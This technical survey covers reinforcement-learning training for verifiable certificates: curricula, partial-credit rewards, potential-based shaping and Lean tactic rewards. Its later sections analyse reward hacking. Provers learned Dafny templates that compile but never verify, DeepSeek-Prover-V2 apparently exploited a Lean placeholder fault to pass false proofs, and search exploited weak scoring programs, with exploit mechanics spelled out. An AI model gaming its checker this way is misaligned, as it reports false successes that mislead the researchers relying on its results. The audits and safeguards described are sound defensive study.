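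Shehper, Medina-Mardones and colleagues (2024) turned this search into a reinforcement-learning task in *What makes math problems hard for reinforcement learning*. With two generators there are 12 possible moves, so there are about $10^{21}$ sequences of 20 moves, and nearly all of them earn no reward. Earlier searches had found only sequences shorter than 1,000 moves. Others had proved that for some presentations the length of the shortest sequence grows faster than exponentially with the presentation's length. Their formula gives 65,536 moves at length 13. The shortest unsolved presentation also has length 13, but the proof does not cover it.

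Shehper and colleagues tested 1,190 presentations. Their reinforcement-learning agent solved more of them than breadth-first search, which tries all short sequences before longer ones. It did not solve more than greedy search, which always continues from the shortest presentation found so far. However, it solved some presentations that were hard for greedy search, including two that all their search programs had at first failed to solve.

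The results also suggest that appearance can be a poor guide to difficulty. One of those two presentations differs by a single letter from a presentation equivalent to the famous unsolved one of length 13. A curriculum sorted by length would put this nearly identical pair side by side.

Shehper and colleagues also proposed *supermoves*, which combine several moves into one. If each supermove replaces five ordinary moves, a certificate of 1,000 moves shrinks to 200. With a 0.99 chance of getting each step right, the chance of success would rise from about 0.004 percent to 13 percent. This estimate is too pessimistic, since every move can be reversed and a wrong one need not ruin the attempt, but shorter sequences are still easier to find.

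*The Two-Hump Problem* (2026) builds on this work and explains why an obvious curriculum, made by scrambling the trivial presentation with random moves, fails. Each scrambled presentation has a known solution, much like a formula built around a hidden assignment. But the presentations are either trivially easy or reduce back to known hard cases, with little in between for a model to learn from. The paper also mentions a 2025 project by Zhang and colleagues that combines reinforcement learning with formal verification in Lean and lemmas extracted by a language model.

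### Forgetting and the target distribution

When a curriculum moves on, the model stops practising earlier material. Zeng and colleagues' moving range drops its lowest levels, which is safe only as long as harder problems exercise the same skills. Dong and Ma's prover trains on proofs from the last three iterations, and they warn that over many iterations it may forget skills from its initial training. They therefore periodically return to the original model, retrain it on every correct proof found so far, and continue from there. Certificates make this easy to organise, since an accepted proof stays valid, at least under the same version of the checker.

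Liu and colleagues name forgetting as one possible reason why gains on other tasks level off. After a third stage, the smaller model's average on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and coding fell from 48.2 to 46.9 percent. The larger model's average rose from 63.4 to 64.8 percent, but the whole rise came from a set of graduate-level science questions. These differences are small, and so are the tests. One benchmark has only 60 problems, so a single answer changes its score by 1.7 points.

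A model can also progress through a curriculum without improving much on the instances that matter. After two stages, Liu and colleagues' larger model had gained 28.1 points on hard satisfiability problems but an average of only 1.8 across the five other benchmarks. Logic puzzles are unlikely to teach much graduate-level science, and the small gain may not matter to someone who only wants satisfying assignments. But gains can also fail to transfer within a single certificate task if the curriculum's instances differ from those drawn from $\mu$, the distribution the model will be used on.

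Training on varied problems seems to help. *Formal Mathematics Statement Curriculum Learning* used expert iteration to train a prover on extra statements without proofs. When the statements varied enough in difficulty, the prover solved progressively harder ones and eventually improved on the target problems too. Zeng and colleagues found that results on 50 environments outside the training set improved steadily as the number of training environments increased from 1 to 4, 16 and 256, even though a single environment can generate unlimited problems.

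A simple precaution is to draw a fixed share of every batch, perhaps a tenth, directly from $\mu$. Early in training, most attempts at these problems will fail and the model will learn nothing from them, but their acceptance rate shows whether the curriculum is working. If that rate stays flat while the difficulty level rises, the generator is producing the wrong kind of difficulty.

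## Partial credit for rejected certificates

Partial credit changes the reward so that some rejected outputs score higher than others, whereas an easier curriculum keeps the reward the same and gives the model accepted certificates to learn from. When every attempt in a group fails, a yes-or-no reward gives them all the same score, so GRPO doesn't update the model. If one failed attempt scores 0.3 and the others score 0.1, GRPO updates the model, but the update may not make accepted certificates more likely.

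### What a checker can report besides rejection

A partial output counts as progress if the model would pass more often by continuing from it than by starting afresh. The signals that a checker can cheaply provide meet this standard only under certain conditions:

| The checker reports | It measures progress when | It misleads when |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the output parses | the model is still learning the format | a fixed template parses too |
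| Whether the code compiles | broken syntax causes most rejections | trivial code compiles |
| The first failing step | the steps follow a set procedure | valid steps can lead nowhere |
| The number of constraints met | meeting one constraint doesn't break another | constraints conflict |
| The size of a numerical violation | only good certificates come close | a useless certificate comes close |

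The size of the violation works badly as partial credit for the divisor checker. For 240 and 46 with the answer 2, the violation is the distance between $240u + 46v$ and 2. The certificate $(-9, 46)$ is one digit away from the valid $(-9, 47)$, but its sum is −44, so its violation is 46. The certificate $(0, 0)$ takes no arithmetic and has a violation of only 2. No wrong certificate has a smaller violation, because $240u + 46v$ is always even, so rewarding small violations would teach the model to write zeros.

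A small violation can also come with a much larger error when the variables are real numbers. The equations $x + y = 2$ and $x + 1.0001y = 2.0001$ have only one solution, $x = y = 1$. The point $(2, 0)$ satisfies the first equation exactly and misses the second by only 0.0001, but both of its coordinates are off by 1.

Counting satisfied constraints fails most clearly on unsatisfiable formulas. Take three variables and all eight possible clauses on them, one for each pattern of signs. Every assignment violates exactly one clause, so a reward equal to the share of satisfied clauses is 0.875 for any output. If a formula contains these eight clauses among 400, an assignment may satisfy 399 of them and receive 0.9975, although no certificate exists. Satisfiable formulas have a milder version of the problem. Random values satisfy seven clauses in eight on average, and an assignment that violates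 one clause may differ from every satisfying assignment in dozens of variables. The count is still of some use, since some conventional solvers search by changing one variable at a time to reduce the number of violated clauses.

Under a yes-or-no reward, an impossible instance only wastes compute, because every attempt earns the same reward. With partial credit, attempts at an impossible instance can earn different amounts and so affect what the model learns. Dong and Ma found many unprovable statements among automatically translated theorems, and partial credit on these would train the model on proofs that can never succeed.

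### The price of a bonus

Suppose output that compiles earns 0.1 and accepted output earns 1. A template that always compiles and never passes earns 0.1 every time. A real attempt compiles half the time and passes with probability $p$, so it earns

$$p \cdot 1 + (0.5 - p) \cdot 0.1 = 0.05 + 0.9p$$

on average. This exceeds 0.1 only if $p$ is above 5.6 percent. If the model passes 3 percent of the time when it really tries, a real attempt is worth 0.077, and training shifts probability towards the template. Under a plain yes-or-no reward the real attempt would be worth 0.03 and the template nothing, so the bonus reverses the direction of learning.

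In general, if the bonus is $b$ and a real attempt compiles with probability $c$, the attempt pays only if

$$p > \frac{b\,(1-c)}{1-b}.$$

| Bonus | Needed $p$ if half of real attempts compile | Needed $p$ if 90 percent compile |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| 0.1 | 5.6% | 1.1% |
| 0.2 | 12.5% | 2.5% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 10% |

If an attempt earns 0.5 for compiling and 1 for passing the checker, a model whose attempts compile half the time would have to pass every time it compiled to match the average reward of a model that always compiles but never passes. Tan's Dafny reward gives 0.1 for compiling and 1 for verifying. In one Dafny run, the model did learn to write programs that compiled but didn't verify.

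GRPO makes the trap worse. Suppose seven attempts in a group of eight use the template and earn 0.1 each, and the eighth is a real attempt. If the real attempt passes, its advantage is 2.65. If it compiles and fails, it also earns 0.1, and the group gives no update. If it doesn't compile, its advantage is −2.65. GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, so losing 0.1 counts as much as gaining 0.9. If a real attempt passes with probability $p$ and fails to compile half the time, its average advantage is $2.65\,(p - 0.5)$, which is positive only if $p$ is above 50 percent. Without the division, the threshold returns to 5.6 percent.

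Ji and colleagues train only on groups that contain both passes and failures. A lone real attempt then affects the model only when it passes, so the template loses its advantage in the example. But this rule also discards every group in which nothing passes, and partial credit was meant to help those groups. Tan's looser version of the rule keeps them, so the template still has its advantage.

### Potential-based shaping

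Reinforcement learning researchers have long added intermediate rewards to speed up learning, a practice called *reward shaping*. These rewards can also teach an agent the wrong behavior. In a 1998 case, an agent learning to ride a bicycle to a goal rode in a loop instead, collecting the extra reward on each lap.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identified a kind of extra reward that avoids this. They assign a number $\Phi(s)$, the *potential*, to every state $s$. For a model writing a certificate, the state is the instance together with the text so far. A step from state $s$ to state $s'$ then earns the extra reward

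$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s),$$

where $\gamma$ is a discount factor, at most 1, that makes later rewards count for less. Ng and colleagues proved that the best policy under the original reward is still best after this addition. They also proved a converse, that any other kind of extra reward may change the best policy unless something more is known about the task. A rider who goes round in a loop returns to the same potential, so with $\gamma = 1$ a lap earns nothing.

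The proof rests on a cancellation. With $\gamma = 1$ and the states $s_0, s_1, \dots, s_N$, the extra rewards add up to

$$[\Phi(s_1) - \Phi(s_0)] + [\Phi(s_2) - \Phi(s_1)] + \dots + [\Phi(s_N) - \Phi(s_{N-1})] = \Phi(s_N) - \Phi(s_0).$$

Every potential in between appears once with a plus and once with a minus. The same thing happens with a discount. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, writes the total reward of a finite sequence as

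$$U_\Phi = U + \gamma^N \Phi(s_N) - \Phi(s_0),$$

where $U$ is the total without shaping. The term $\Phi(s_0)$ depends only on the instance, so nothing the model writes can change it. But $\Phi(s_N)$ depends on where the attempt ends, which the model does control. The potential must therefore be zero at the end of every attempt.

Grześ gives an example with two endings. One has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and the other has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. With shaping, the last step is worth $1000\gamma$ for the worse ending and $100 + 10\gamma$ for the better one, so shaping favors the worse ending whenever $\gamma$ is above about 0.1. The condition applies however the sequence stops, including when a language model's attempt is cut off at the length limit.

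Euclid's algorithm on 240 and 46, written as a five-row table, illustrates proper shaping. The potential rises by 0.1 with each correct row and drops to 0 at the first wrong row.

| After writing | Potential, accepted attempt | Reward | Potential, rejected attempt | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 0.1 | +0.1 | 0.1 | +0.1 |
| Row 2 | 0.2 | +0.1 | 0.2 | +0.1 |
| Row 3 | 0.3 | +0.1 | 0.3 | +0.1 |
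| Row 4 | 0.4 | +0.1 | 0 (wrong row) | −0.3 |
| Row 5 | 0.5 | +0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Certificate, then verdict | 0 | 1 − 0.5 = +0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | 1 | | 0 |

Each attempt's total equals its plain yes-or-no reward. The rejected attempt had gained 0.3, which it loses at the row that contains the mistake.

A bonus of 0.1 for rejected code that compiles amounts to a potential of 0.1 that is never subtracted at the end of the attempt, so the guarantee no longer holds. A model that always passes would still rank first, since 1 is more than 0.1. But the bonus changes the order of imperfect models, as it did for the template and the real attempt, and models are imperfect for nearly all of training. A bonus that accumulates can even rank a failing model above one that always passes. If every valid line earns 0.05 with no limit, a failed proof padded with 30 idle lines earns 1.5, whereas an accepted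 five-line proof earns 1.25, including the 1 for passing.

Whether proper shaping speeds up early learning depends on the training algorithm. GRPO gives one number to a whole attempt, and the shaped total is the same as the verdict, so shaping has no effect. If an algorithm instead credits each step with all the rewards after it, shaping changes individual updates, but the average update is still the gradient of the acceptance rate, because shaping shifts every model's expected total by the same constant. If the model passes once in a thousand attempts, that gradient is as tiny as before, and shaping can only reduce the noise around it. A faster start requires an algorithm that uses a discount or a critic to credit a step mainly with the rewards soon after it, so that the model gets its 0.1 for the first row even if it never finishes the table.

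### Tactic-level rewards from Lean

Kim and Yun use Lean to say where a proof went wrong and pass that on to the model as step-by-step rewards. A Lean proof is a list of tactics, and Lean reports which of them caused errors. The method works as follows:

1. Lean splits each proof into tactics, and the training program sorts them by position.
2. If Lean accepts the proof, every tactic scores 1.
3. If Lean rejects it, each tactic before the first error scores −0.05. The tactic with the first error and all tactics after it score −0.1.
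4. The program subtracts the share of accepted proofs in the group from each score.
5. It adds the result to the ordinary GRPO advantage, but only on the first token of each tactic.

Kim and Yun call the rule in step 3 *first-error propagation*. Lean may report no error in a later tactic itself, but the model wrote that tactic to continue a broken proof. Step 5 reflects the structure of Lean code, where a tactic's first token is usually its name, such as `intro` or `apply`, which determines what the tactic will try to do.

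With four attempts, one of them accepted, the numbers come out like this:

| Token | GRPO advantage | Tactic term | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| First token of a tactic, accepted proof | 1.73 | 0.75 | 2.48 |
| First token of a tactic before the error, rejected proof | −0.58 | −0.30 | −0.88 |
| First token of a tactic from the error on, rejected proof | −0.58 | −0.35 | −0.93 |

All other tokens get only the GRPO advantage. No tactic in a rejected proof gets a positive number, so a template that always fails can't gain reward. This makes the scheme safer than a compilation bonus. But a valid step and a failing step in a rejected proof differ by only 0.05, so most of the tactic term repeats whether the proof passed and concentrates that signal on the tactic names. Lean's information about where the error lies matters most when all four attempts fail, because the GRPO advantages are then zero, and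 valid tactics get −0.05 while failing ones get −0.1.

Timeouts are an exception that could cause trouble. Kim and Yun score a proof that runs out of time as 0 throughout, slightly higher than the −0.05 for a quick failure.

They trained two provers with 7 billion parameters on 10,000 theorems, with four attempts per theorem, and tested them on miniF2F's competition problems and ProofNet's undergraduate mathematics problems. One prover, STP-Lean, comes from Dong and Ma's self-play system. The other, DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, first had extra training on 500,000 of that system's proofs, because without it the model wrote poor proofs during reinforcement learning. The table gives the percentage of problems solved within 32 and 64 attempts.

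| Model and reward | miniF2F, 32 | miniF2F, 64 | ProofNet, 32 | ProofNet, 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STP-Lean, before training | 55.9 | 56.7 | 17.2 | 19.1 |
| Verdict only | 55.7 | 57.9 | 17.4 | 19.0 |
| Verdict and tactics | 57.1 | 59.2 | 18.6 | 19.0 |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, before training | 54.9 | 57.2 | 16.8 | 17.7 |
| Verdict only | 55.3 | 57.4 | 16.8 | 17.6 |
| Verdict and tactics | 56.3 | 57.8 | 17.6 | 18.5 |

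The tactic rewards beat verdict-only training in seven of eight comparisons. In the eighth, STP-Lean on ProofNet with 64 attempts, they did no better than verdict-only training, and neither method improved on the starting model. The gains are small, between one and three problems each, on test sets of 244 problems for miniF2F and 186 for ProofNet. They are consistent enough to take seriously, but the eight results are not independent, because they come from only two models, and each model's trained weights were used on both tests.

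Training with the tactic rewards but without the verdict worked less well. STP-Lean solved 17.9 percent of ProofNet within 64 attempts, less than before training. Kim and Yun attribute this to step scores giving frequent feedback but no overall goal, so the model converges too early.

Their other experiments with STP-Lean help separate the effects of the method's parts. Putting the tactic term on every token of a tactic, on its last token or on a few uncertain tokens gave 57.1 to 57.8 percent on miniF2F within 64 attempts, compared with 59.2 for the first token. Scoring all tactics in a rejected proof −0.1, which discards Lean's information about the error, gave 58.7 percent on miniF2F and 18.1 on ProofNet. Widening the gap by scoring failing tactics −0.5 gave 59.2 on miniF2F and 18.6 on ProofNet. So most of the miniF2F gain remains without knowing where the error was, and a stronger signal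 about the error didn't help further. I think the emphasis on tactic names accounts for much of the gain, though differences of one or two problems are too small to confirm this.

### Does shaping theory cover these rewards?

Kim and Yun relate their scores to potential-based shaping. Their ideal potential is the probability that the model will complete the proof so far into a valid one. They assume that a proof can't recover from an error, so this probability rises with every valid tactic and falls to zero at the first mistake. Their three scores follow the same order, highest for accepted proofs, lower for valid steps in failed proofs and lowest for failing steps. They present this as an interpretation and say it doesn't guarantee that the optimum stays the same.

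That caution is right, and even the word "approximation" overstates what the mathematics supports. Kim and Yun write their scores as differences of a potential by starting from 0 at the end of each proof and working backwards. If an accepted proof has three tactics that score 1 each, the potential at its start must be −3. If a rejected proof of the same theorem has one valid tactic and two failing ones, which score −0.05, −0.1 and −0.1, the potential at its start must be 0.25. But both proofs start from the same state, the bare theorem, and a potential must give each state a single value. Without that requirement, the construction can represent any rewards, such as one point for every blank line.

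The theorem also concerns the total reward of an attempt, whereas Kim and Yun credit each tactic only with its own score. They also tried following the theory by crediting tactics with the rewards that followed, and got 57.5 percent on miniF2F instead of 59.2.

The assumption about valid steps is also shaky. In one problem from the 2019 International Mathematical Olympiad, the task is to find every function on the integers with $f(2a) + 2f(b) = f(f(a+b))$. The trained model substituted nine pairs of small numbers, simplified the results, and then called `omega`, a tactic for linear arithmetic that cannot reason about an unknown function. Lean flagged only `omega`, because the nine substitutions were valid, but they made no progress toward a proof. A true probability of success would have started falling when the model chose that route.

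### Format rewards and finer rewards for accepted proofs

If Ji and colleagues add their format reward of 0.2 to the verdict's 1.0, a well-formatted template earns 0.2. Real attempts that get the format right 95 percent of the time earn more than that on average if they pass more than 1 percent of the time. The format reward probably had little effect in their run, because they had first trained the model to imitate about 7,000 examples in the required format and found that its outputs already followed it. When every attempt in a group earns the same 0.2, subtracting the group's average reward cancels it.

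They also tried finer rewards, based on Lean's record of the proof:

- **Tactic count.** Fewer tactics are supposed to mean a more elegant proof, although the formula as printed adds the number of tactics to the reward and would favour longer ones.
- **Automation.** Powerful tactics earn more than elementary ones.
- **State change.** A tactic earns more if it reduces the number of goals left to prove.

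Rewarding a tactic only when it reduces the number of open goals gives no credit for some useful steps. The natural first step in proving "A and B" is to split it into two goals, but this earns nothing because it doubles the number of goals. In Ji and colleagues' example, a three-tactic proof about a shifted line, only the final tactic closes a goal.

A model that solved 63.1 percent of miniF2F within 32 attempts reached 68.4 percent after training on the simple reward. Separately adding terms for tactic count, automation and state change gave 69.2, 68.0 and 67.2 percent, so the best of the three gained two problems over the simple reward and the worst lost three. But Ji and colleagues added these terms only when Lean accepted the proof. The experiment therefore tests whether some accepted proofs should get more reward than others, not whether rejected proofs should get any.

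### Starting dense and switching to the verdict

Partial credit has stronger support in some settings outside certificate checking. In *T1*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained a 122-billion-parameter model to carry out long tasks in a Linux terminal. Each attempt at a task can take over 300 commands, and the task's verifier runs separate tests on the result. In their first try at training with a pass-or-fail reward, the model never beat the one they started from. They then rewarded the number of tests passed, and after three rounds through the training tasks, the share of benchmark tasks solved rose from 49.4 to 64.0 percent.

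Comparing the two campaigns doesn't isolate the effect of the reward. Yang and colleagues' earlier tasks reported only pass or fail, so the later campaign probably used different tasks, and they also made several changes to stabilise training. They knew that a model could exploit a reward based on the number of tests passed, and they filtered out tasks with weak verifiers and monitored whether attempts grew longer. Because the reward uses the absolute number of tests passed, passing 6 of 20 earns more than passing 5 of 5. This suits their aim of giving hard tasks more weight but would be odd for certificates.

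Results on shorter programming problems are less encouraging. *Beyond Binary* (2026) reports that rewarding the share of tests passed can produce a worse model than rewarding only complete solutions. It attributes this to a "cardinality bias" in partial credit, which presumably means that the reward depends on how many tests pass but not on which ones. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026), which uses a learned verifier to grade responses against checklists, argues that partial credit changes the training target because incomplete responses now earn some reward.

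*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) proposes dense rewards for behaviour that the starting model almost never produces. For a sequence-generation task, it bases the reward on edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn one sequence into another. Edit distance requires a known target, which a certificate checker doesn't have. Instances built backwards from a hidden assignment have a known target, but rewarding closeness to it would penalise every other valid certificate.

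An obvious compromise is to give partial credit at first, when almost no certificates pass, and switch to the checker's pass-or-fail verdict once the model passes often enough to learn from it. This keeps the early signal and restores the right target before training ends. Controlled tests of this switch on certificates seem to be missing from the work of 2025 and 2026. Yang and colleagues switched in the opposite direction, from the verdict to partial credit.

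Gradually fading the partial-credit bonus won't work well with GRPO. In a group where nothing passes, dividing by the standard deviation gives a bonus of 0.001 the same effect as one of 0.1, so shrinking the bonus doesn't weaken its effect there until it reaches zero. It is simpler to remove the bonus at a chosen acceptance rate, or to stop dividing by the standard deviation. After the bonus is removed, a method with a critic needs some time to adjust because the critic learned to predict the old reward.

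### Choosing between partial credit, curriculum and text feedback

The third way to use a rejection is to show the checker's message to the model, which lets the reward stay pass or fail. Ji and colleagues compared this with ordinary reinforcement learning, using the same algorithm and reward. On miniF2F with 32 attempts, one model went from 63.1 percent to 65.5 with ordinary training and to 68.4 with Lean's messages. The other stayed at 75.6 with ordinary training and reached 76.6 with messages. The first model's initial drafts, written before it saw any message, solved only 64.7 percent, so the advantage came from revision. Tan also let a model revise its Dafny code in response to the verifier, and training raised its verified pass rate from 9.7 to 31.1 percent on tasks from which he had removed weak specifications.

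Text feedback requires extra calls to the checker and a model that can use the message. "The sum is −44, not 2" is easy to act on, but "clause 212 is false" may only lead to a long series of repairs that break other clauses.

A reasonable order of choice, then, is this:

1. If most outputs don't parse, teach the format by imitation, or with a small format reward that ends once nearly every output parses.
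2. If the model sometimes passes easier instances of the same kind, use a curriculum. Every reward then still comes from an accepted certificate.
3. If the model's failures are near misses that the checker can describe, let it see the message and try again, and reward only the final verdict.
4. Use partial credit if easier instances don't exist or don't help and the messages don't lead to repairs.

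Partial credit therefore needs two tests before it is used. The first calculates how often a real attempt must pass to beat the best template. If the model passes less often than that, the bonus can be reduced until the model clears the threshold, or, with GRPO, the division by the standard deviation can be left out. The second test uses instances that the model passes occasionally. It cuts off some failed attempts where they had earned the most credit and lets the model continue from there. If those continuations pass no more often than fresh attempts, the credit isn't measuring progress. Once about 10 percent of attempts pass, the model can learn enough from the verdict alone, and the bonus can be removed.

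## False certificates that a faulty checker accepts

When the reward depends only on the checker's verdict, a wrong certificate that gets past a fault in the checker earns the same reward as a correct one. The faulty divisor checkers shown earlier had errors in their tests or arithmetic. In the Lean cases below, the core mathematical check worked, but the software around it either failed to run the check or misread its result.

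### The kernel and the software around it

A Lean proof passes through several programs before it earns a reward:

1. The parser reads the text of the file.
2. The front end runs the tactics and builds a *proof term*, an object that spells out every inference.
3. The *kernel*, a small program, checks that the term follows Lean's rules and proves the statement.
4. If the term passes, Lean adds the theorem to the *environment*, its store of definitions and theorems that later proofs may use.
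5. The reward function reads Lean's messages and turns them into a number.

Lean's front end is large, and users extend it with their own tactics. A bug in a tactic normally does no harm, because the kernel rejects the bad term that the tactic produces. This protection works only if the kernel checks the theorem and the reward function receives the result. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) calls the kernel the trust boundary, and anything outside that boundary has to be checked by other means.

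Researchers say that a proof *compiles* when Lean processes the file without reporting an error. Lean also has a compiler in the usual sense, which turns Lean programs into machine code, and a proof can use it. For example, a proof that 7,919 is prime can run a program that tries every possible divisor. With the command `decide`, the kernel works through the program's steps. `native_decide` instead runs the program as compiled machine code and uses an axiom that makes the kernel accept the answer. This is much faster, but the result depends on the whole compiler being correct. Ammanamanchi and colleagues report that bugs in this machinery have produced proofs of False, the statement that is never true. Every other statement follows from False, so with one such proof the checker would accept a proof of any statement.

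An *axiom* is a statement that the kernel accepts without proof. Most mathematics in Lean needs at most three axioms, which state that equivalent propositions are equal, that one can choose an element from any nonempty type, and that related elements become equal in a quotient. The placeholder `sorry` brings in another axiom, `sorryAx`, which can prove any statement. If a file states that 1 = 0 and gives `sorry` as the proof, the kernel accepts it, because using an axiom breaks no rule. Lean prints a warning and records that the theorem depends on `sorryAx`.

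A problem file can also declare a statement as an axiom, which lets a model prove the statement by citing it. Software by Ammanamanchi and colleagues flagged 199 uses of axioms or placeholders in ProverBench, DeepSeek's set of 325 problems, and none in the four other benchmarks they examined. They recommend the keyword `proof_wanted`, which makes Lean check that a statement makes sense without letting proofs cite it.

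### DeepSeek-Prover-V2 and the missing theorems

*DeepSeek-Prover-V2* (Ren, Shao and colleagues, 2025) describes two provers, with 671 billion and 7 billion parameters. Both went through reinforcement learning with GRPO, with a reward of 1 if Lean verified the proof and 0 otherwise. On PutnamBench, a set of 658 problems from an undergraduate competition, the larger model solved 49 within 1,024 attempts. The smaller model, writing proofs without reasoning first, solved 13 that the larger one had not, bringing the total to 62. Ren and colleagues presented this as skill discovery by reinforcement learning. They noticed that the smaller model often used lemmas about cardinal numbers, which measure the sizes of sets, and took this for a technique that the larger model lacked.

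The paper's own results, all for 1,024 attempts, contained a warning sign:

| Model | Mode | miniF2F solved | PutnamBench solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | direct | 73.2% | 23 |
| 7 billion | reasoning | 79.9% | 11 |
| 671 billion | direct | 76.7% | 16 |
| 671 billion | reasoning | 86.6% | 49 |

The small model's direct mode was the weakest of the four on school-level problems but the second strongest on the much harder Putnam problems. Reasoning first halved the small model's score on the Putnam problems but helped everywhere else. Real skill with cardinal numbers could explain some of this, but so could a fault in the checker that the direct mode had learned to exploit.

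Lean users found the fault by reading the proofs. *DeepSeek-Prover V2* (Jiang, 2025), a thread on the Lean community's forum, opened on 30 April 2025 with praise for the result. The next day Wang Jingting, who had been running the small model, pointed out that both example proofs in the paper's appendix used `apply?` and contained little else that proved anything. `apply?` helps people write proofs by searching the library for lemmas that fit the current goal. If none finishes the goal, it leaves a placeholder so that the person can carry on. Jason Rute, who researches machine learning for theorem proving, noticed that one proof ignored most of the theorem's assumptions.

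Marco Dos Santos, a developer of Kimina Lean Server, reported that the server classed the first proof as valid only with a placeholder. Pietro Monticone found that both proofs were incomplete in Lean 4.9.0, the version DeepSeek had used, and also contained ordinary errors. Users also searched DeepSeek's published miniF2F solutions for `apply?` and found it in one file, a proof that non-negative numbers whose product is 1 have a sum at least as large as their count. Lean 4.18.0 warned about the placeholder in this file, but Lean 4.9.0 did not.

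Four days later, Rute (2025) explained in *DeepSeek-Prover V2 TODO List* that the fault was in Lean's front end. When a proof combined the placeholder from `apply?` with a mismatch in universe levels, which are labels that Lean attaches to types to keep its logic free of paradoxes, Lean 4.9.0 left the theorem out of the environment without a warning, and the kernel never checked the proof. Lemmas about cardinal numbers can introduce such a mismatch, so the supposed skill was probably part of the exploit. DeepSeek's check seems to have treated the absence of reported problems as success.

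Rute first called this a soundness bug, but Patrick Massot objected that the term refers only to the kernel. The distinction matters because fixing a kernel that accepts a false proof requires changing its code, whereas here it was enough to make sure that the kernel ran.

While tracing the `apply?` fault, users found another in a release candidate of Lean 4.19.0, which reported that a theorem with a placeholder proof depended on no axioms. Lean 4.18.0 had reported the axioms correctly. The kernel was again not at fault. It rejected a user's attempt to derive 1 + 1 = 3 from the theorem, because the theorem was missing from the environment. Ammanamanchi and colleagues say the `apply?` fault affects all versions before 4.20.0, but they may be treating the two faults as one.

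The corrections came piecemeal. Rute asked DeepSeek to recheck every proof and publish the changed scores, and George Tsoukalas, who keeps the PutnamBench leaderboard, confirmed that he had the proofs and would verify each one. InfoQ (2025) quoted Elliot Glazer, lead mathematician at Epoch AI, on the possibility that the PutnamBench proofs hid a placeholder. *Goedel-Prover-V2*, the paper on a rival prover, later gave the large model's record as 47 problems instead of 49. Bodla and Yang cite DeepSeek's technical report for a description of the exploit, so DeepSeek appears to have revised the report, which had first presented the result as a skill. At least three proofs are confirmed false, one on miniF2F and two on PutnamBench. It is less clear how many of the other 11 extra Putnam solutions were genuine.

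*LeanTree* (2025) suggests that the small model beat the large one on these problems because reinforcement learning had taught it the exploit. This fits the table above and the training reward, provided that training and testing used the same Lean version. But Rute wondered in the thread why the model hadn't used `apply?` far more often, since an undetected placeholder can finish any proof. The exploit required two things at once, so the model would rarely have come across it during training. That may be why the model had not started using it on easier problems.

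### An audit of accepted proofs on PutnamBench

In August 2026, Bodla and Yang published a count of accepted proofs that depended on `sorryAx`. They ran three frozen provers on four benchmarks and compared their tree search with ordinary sampling, where the prover writes many proofs independently. They then added `#print axioms` to every proof that had compiled and passed their search for the word `sorry`, and recompiled the file. This command lists the axioms a theorem depends on, including those it inherits from lemmas. They rejected a proof only if the list contained `sorryAx`. If a proof also used one of the suspicious commands, they confirmed that it no longer compiled without that command.

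Only DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter prover lost any proofs, and only on PutnamBench, which by then had 659 problems:

| Method | Attempts per problem | Solved before audit | Solved after | Removed | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | 32 | 13 | 9 | 4 | 31% |
| Sampling | 128 | 18 | 10 | 8 | 44% |
| Tree search | 32 | 27 | 16 | 11 | 41% |
| Tree search | 128 | 44 | 25 | 19 | 43% |

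Bodla and Yang do not attribute the larger counts to the search procedure, and the shares in the last column support their caution. At 128 attempts, the audit removed nearly the same fraction of each method's proofs. Tree search found more proofs overall, so it also found more false ones. Each row comes from a single run, and the difference between 31 and 41 percent at 32 attempts comes from only a few problems.

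The audit also reduced the measured benefit of a larger sampling budget. Increasing the budget from 32 to 128 attempts added five solved problems before the audit but only one after it, so the unaudited numbers overstated the benefit by a factor of five.

These experiments used Lean 4.15.0, in which the fault no longer hides the theorem from the axiom list. The false proofs still passed the reward check, so upgrading Lean was not enough. This is probably because `apply?` inserts its placeholder without the word `sorry` appearing in the proof, so a text scan cannot find it. Kimina Lean Server, which Bodla and Yang used, had classified such a proof correctly in May 2025, so the server's reply may have contained the information needed to reject the false proofs and gone unused.

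The same prover wrote exploit-like proofs for one of 200 physics problems, and none of those proofs compiled. Bodla and Yang suggest that the prover didn't know the physics library well enough to build the surrounding code the exploit needs. The experiment tested a finished model, so it shows that a learned exploit persists after training but not how quickly the model learned it.

### A tool that skipped the kernel

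*NanoProof* (2026) reports a similar failure in other software. Its prover writes one tactic at a time, and a program called the Lean REPL runs each tactic and returns the goals that remain. In an older version of the REPL, the kernel did not check the pieces of proof each tactic supplied, so the prover could close every goal with pieces that did not fit together, and the REPL would report a finished proof.

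On the validation half of miniF2F, 12 such proofs passed. Lean rejected one of them when compiling it as an ordinary file, because part of the proof was missing. The repaired REPL checks the whole term that a tactic has built, including the new pieces inside it. The project also compiles every final proof directly in Lean, bypassing the REPL. This second check would have caught all 12 even if nobody had known about the fault, and it takes only one extra compilation for each proof found.

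### Numerical scoring programs

AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, has a language model repeatedly rewrite a short program and keeps the versions whose output gets the best score from a fixed scorer. The model's parameters don't change, but the search, like training, favors outputs that exploit flaws in the scorer. *Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics* (2026) reports that such a search tends to stall or exploit loopholes unless the score rises smoothly with progress. *Evolving Ranking Functions for Canonical Blow-Ups in Positive Characteristic* (2026) describes apparent perfect scores that came from a weak test suite or a defect in the scoring. The researchers could spot these because AlphaEvolve's display let people inspect the results.

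A small example shows how such a loophole works. Suppose the task is to find a function that is never negative between 0 and 1 and has the lowest possible average. A scorer might test the function at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. The function

$$f(x) = -C\,\big[x\,(x-0.1)\,(x-0.2)\cdots(x-1)\big]^2$$

equals zero at every tested point, so it passes, but it is negative everywhere in between. Multiplying $C$ by ten makes the average ten times lower, so the score has no limit. A finer grid only adds more factors to the product. The test is sound for a function that varies slowly, and the search is free to choose one that doesn't.

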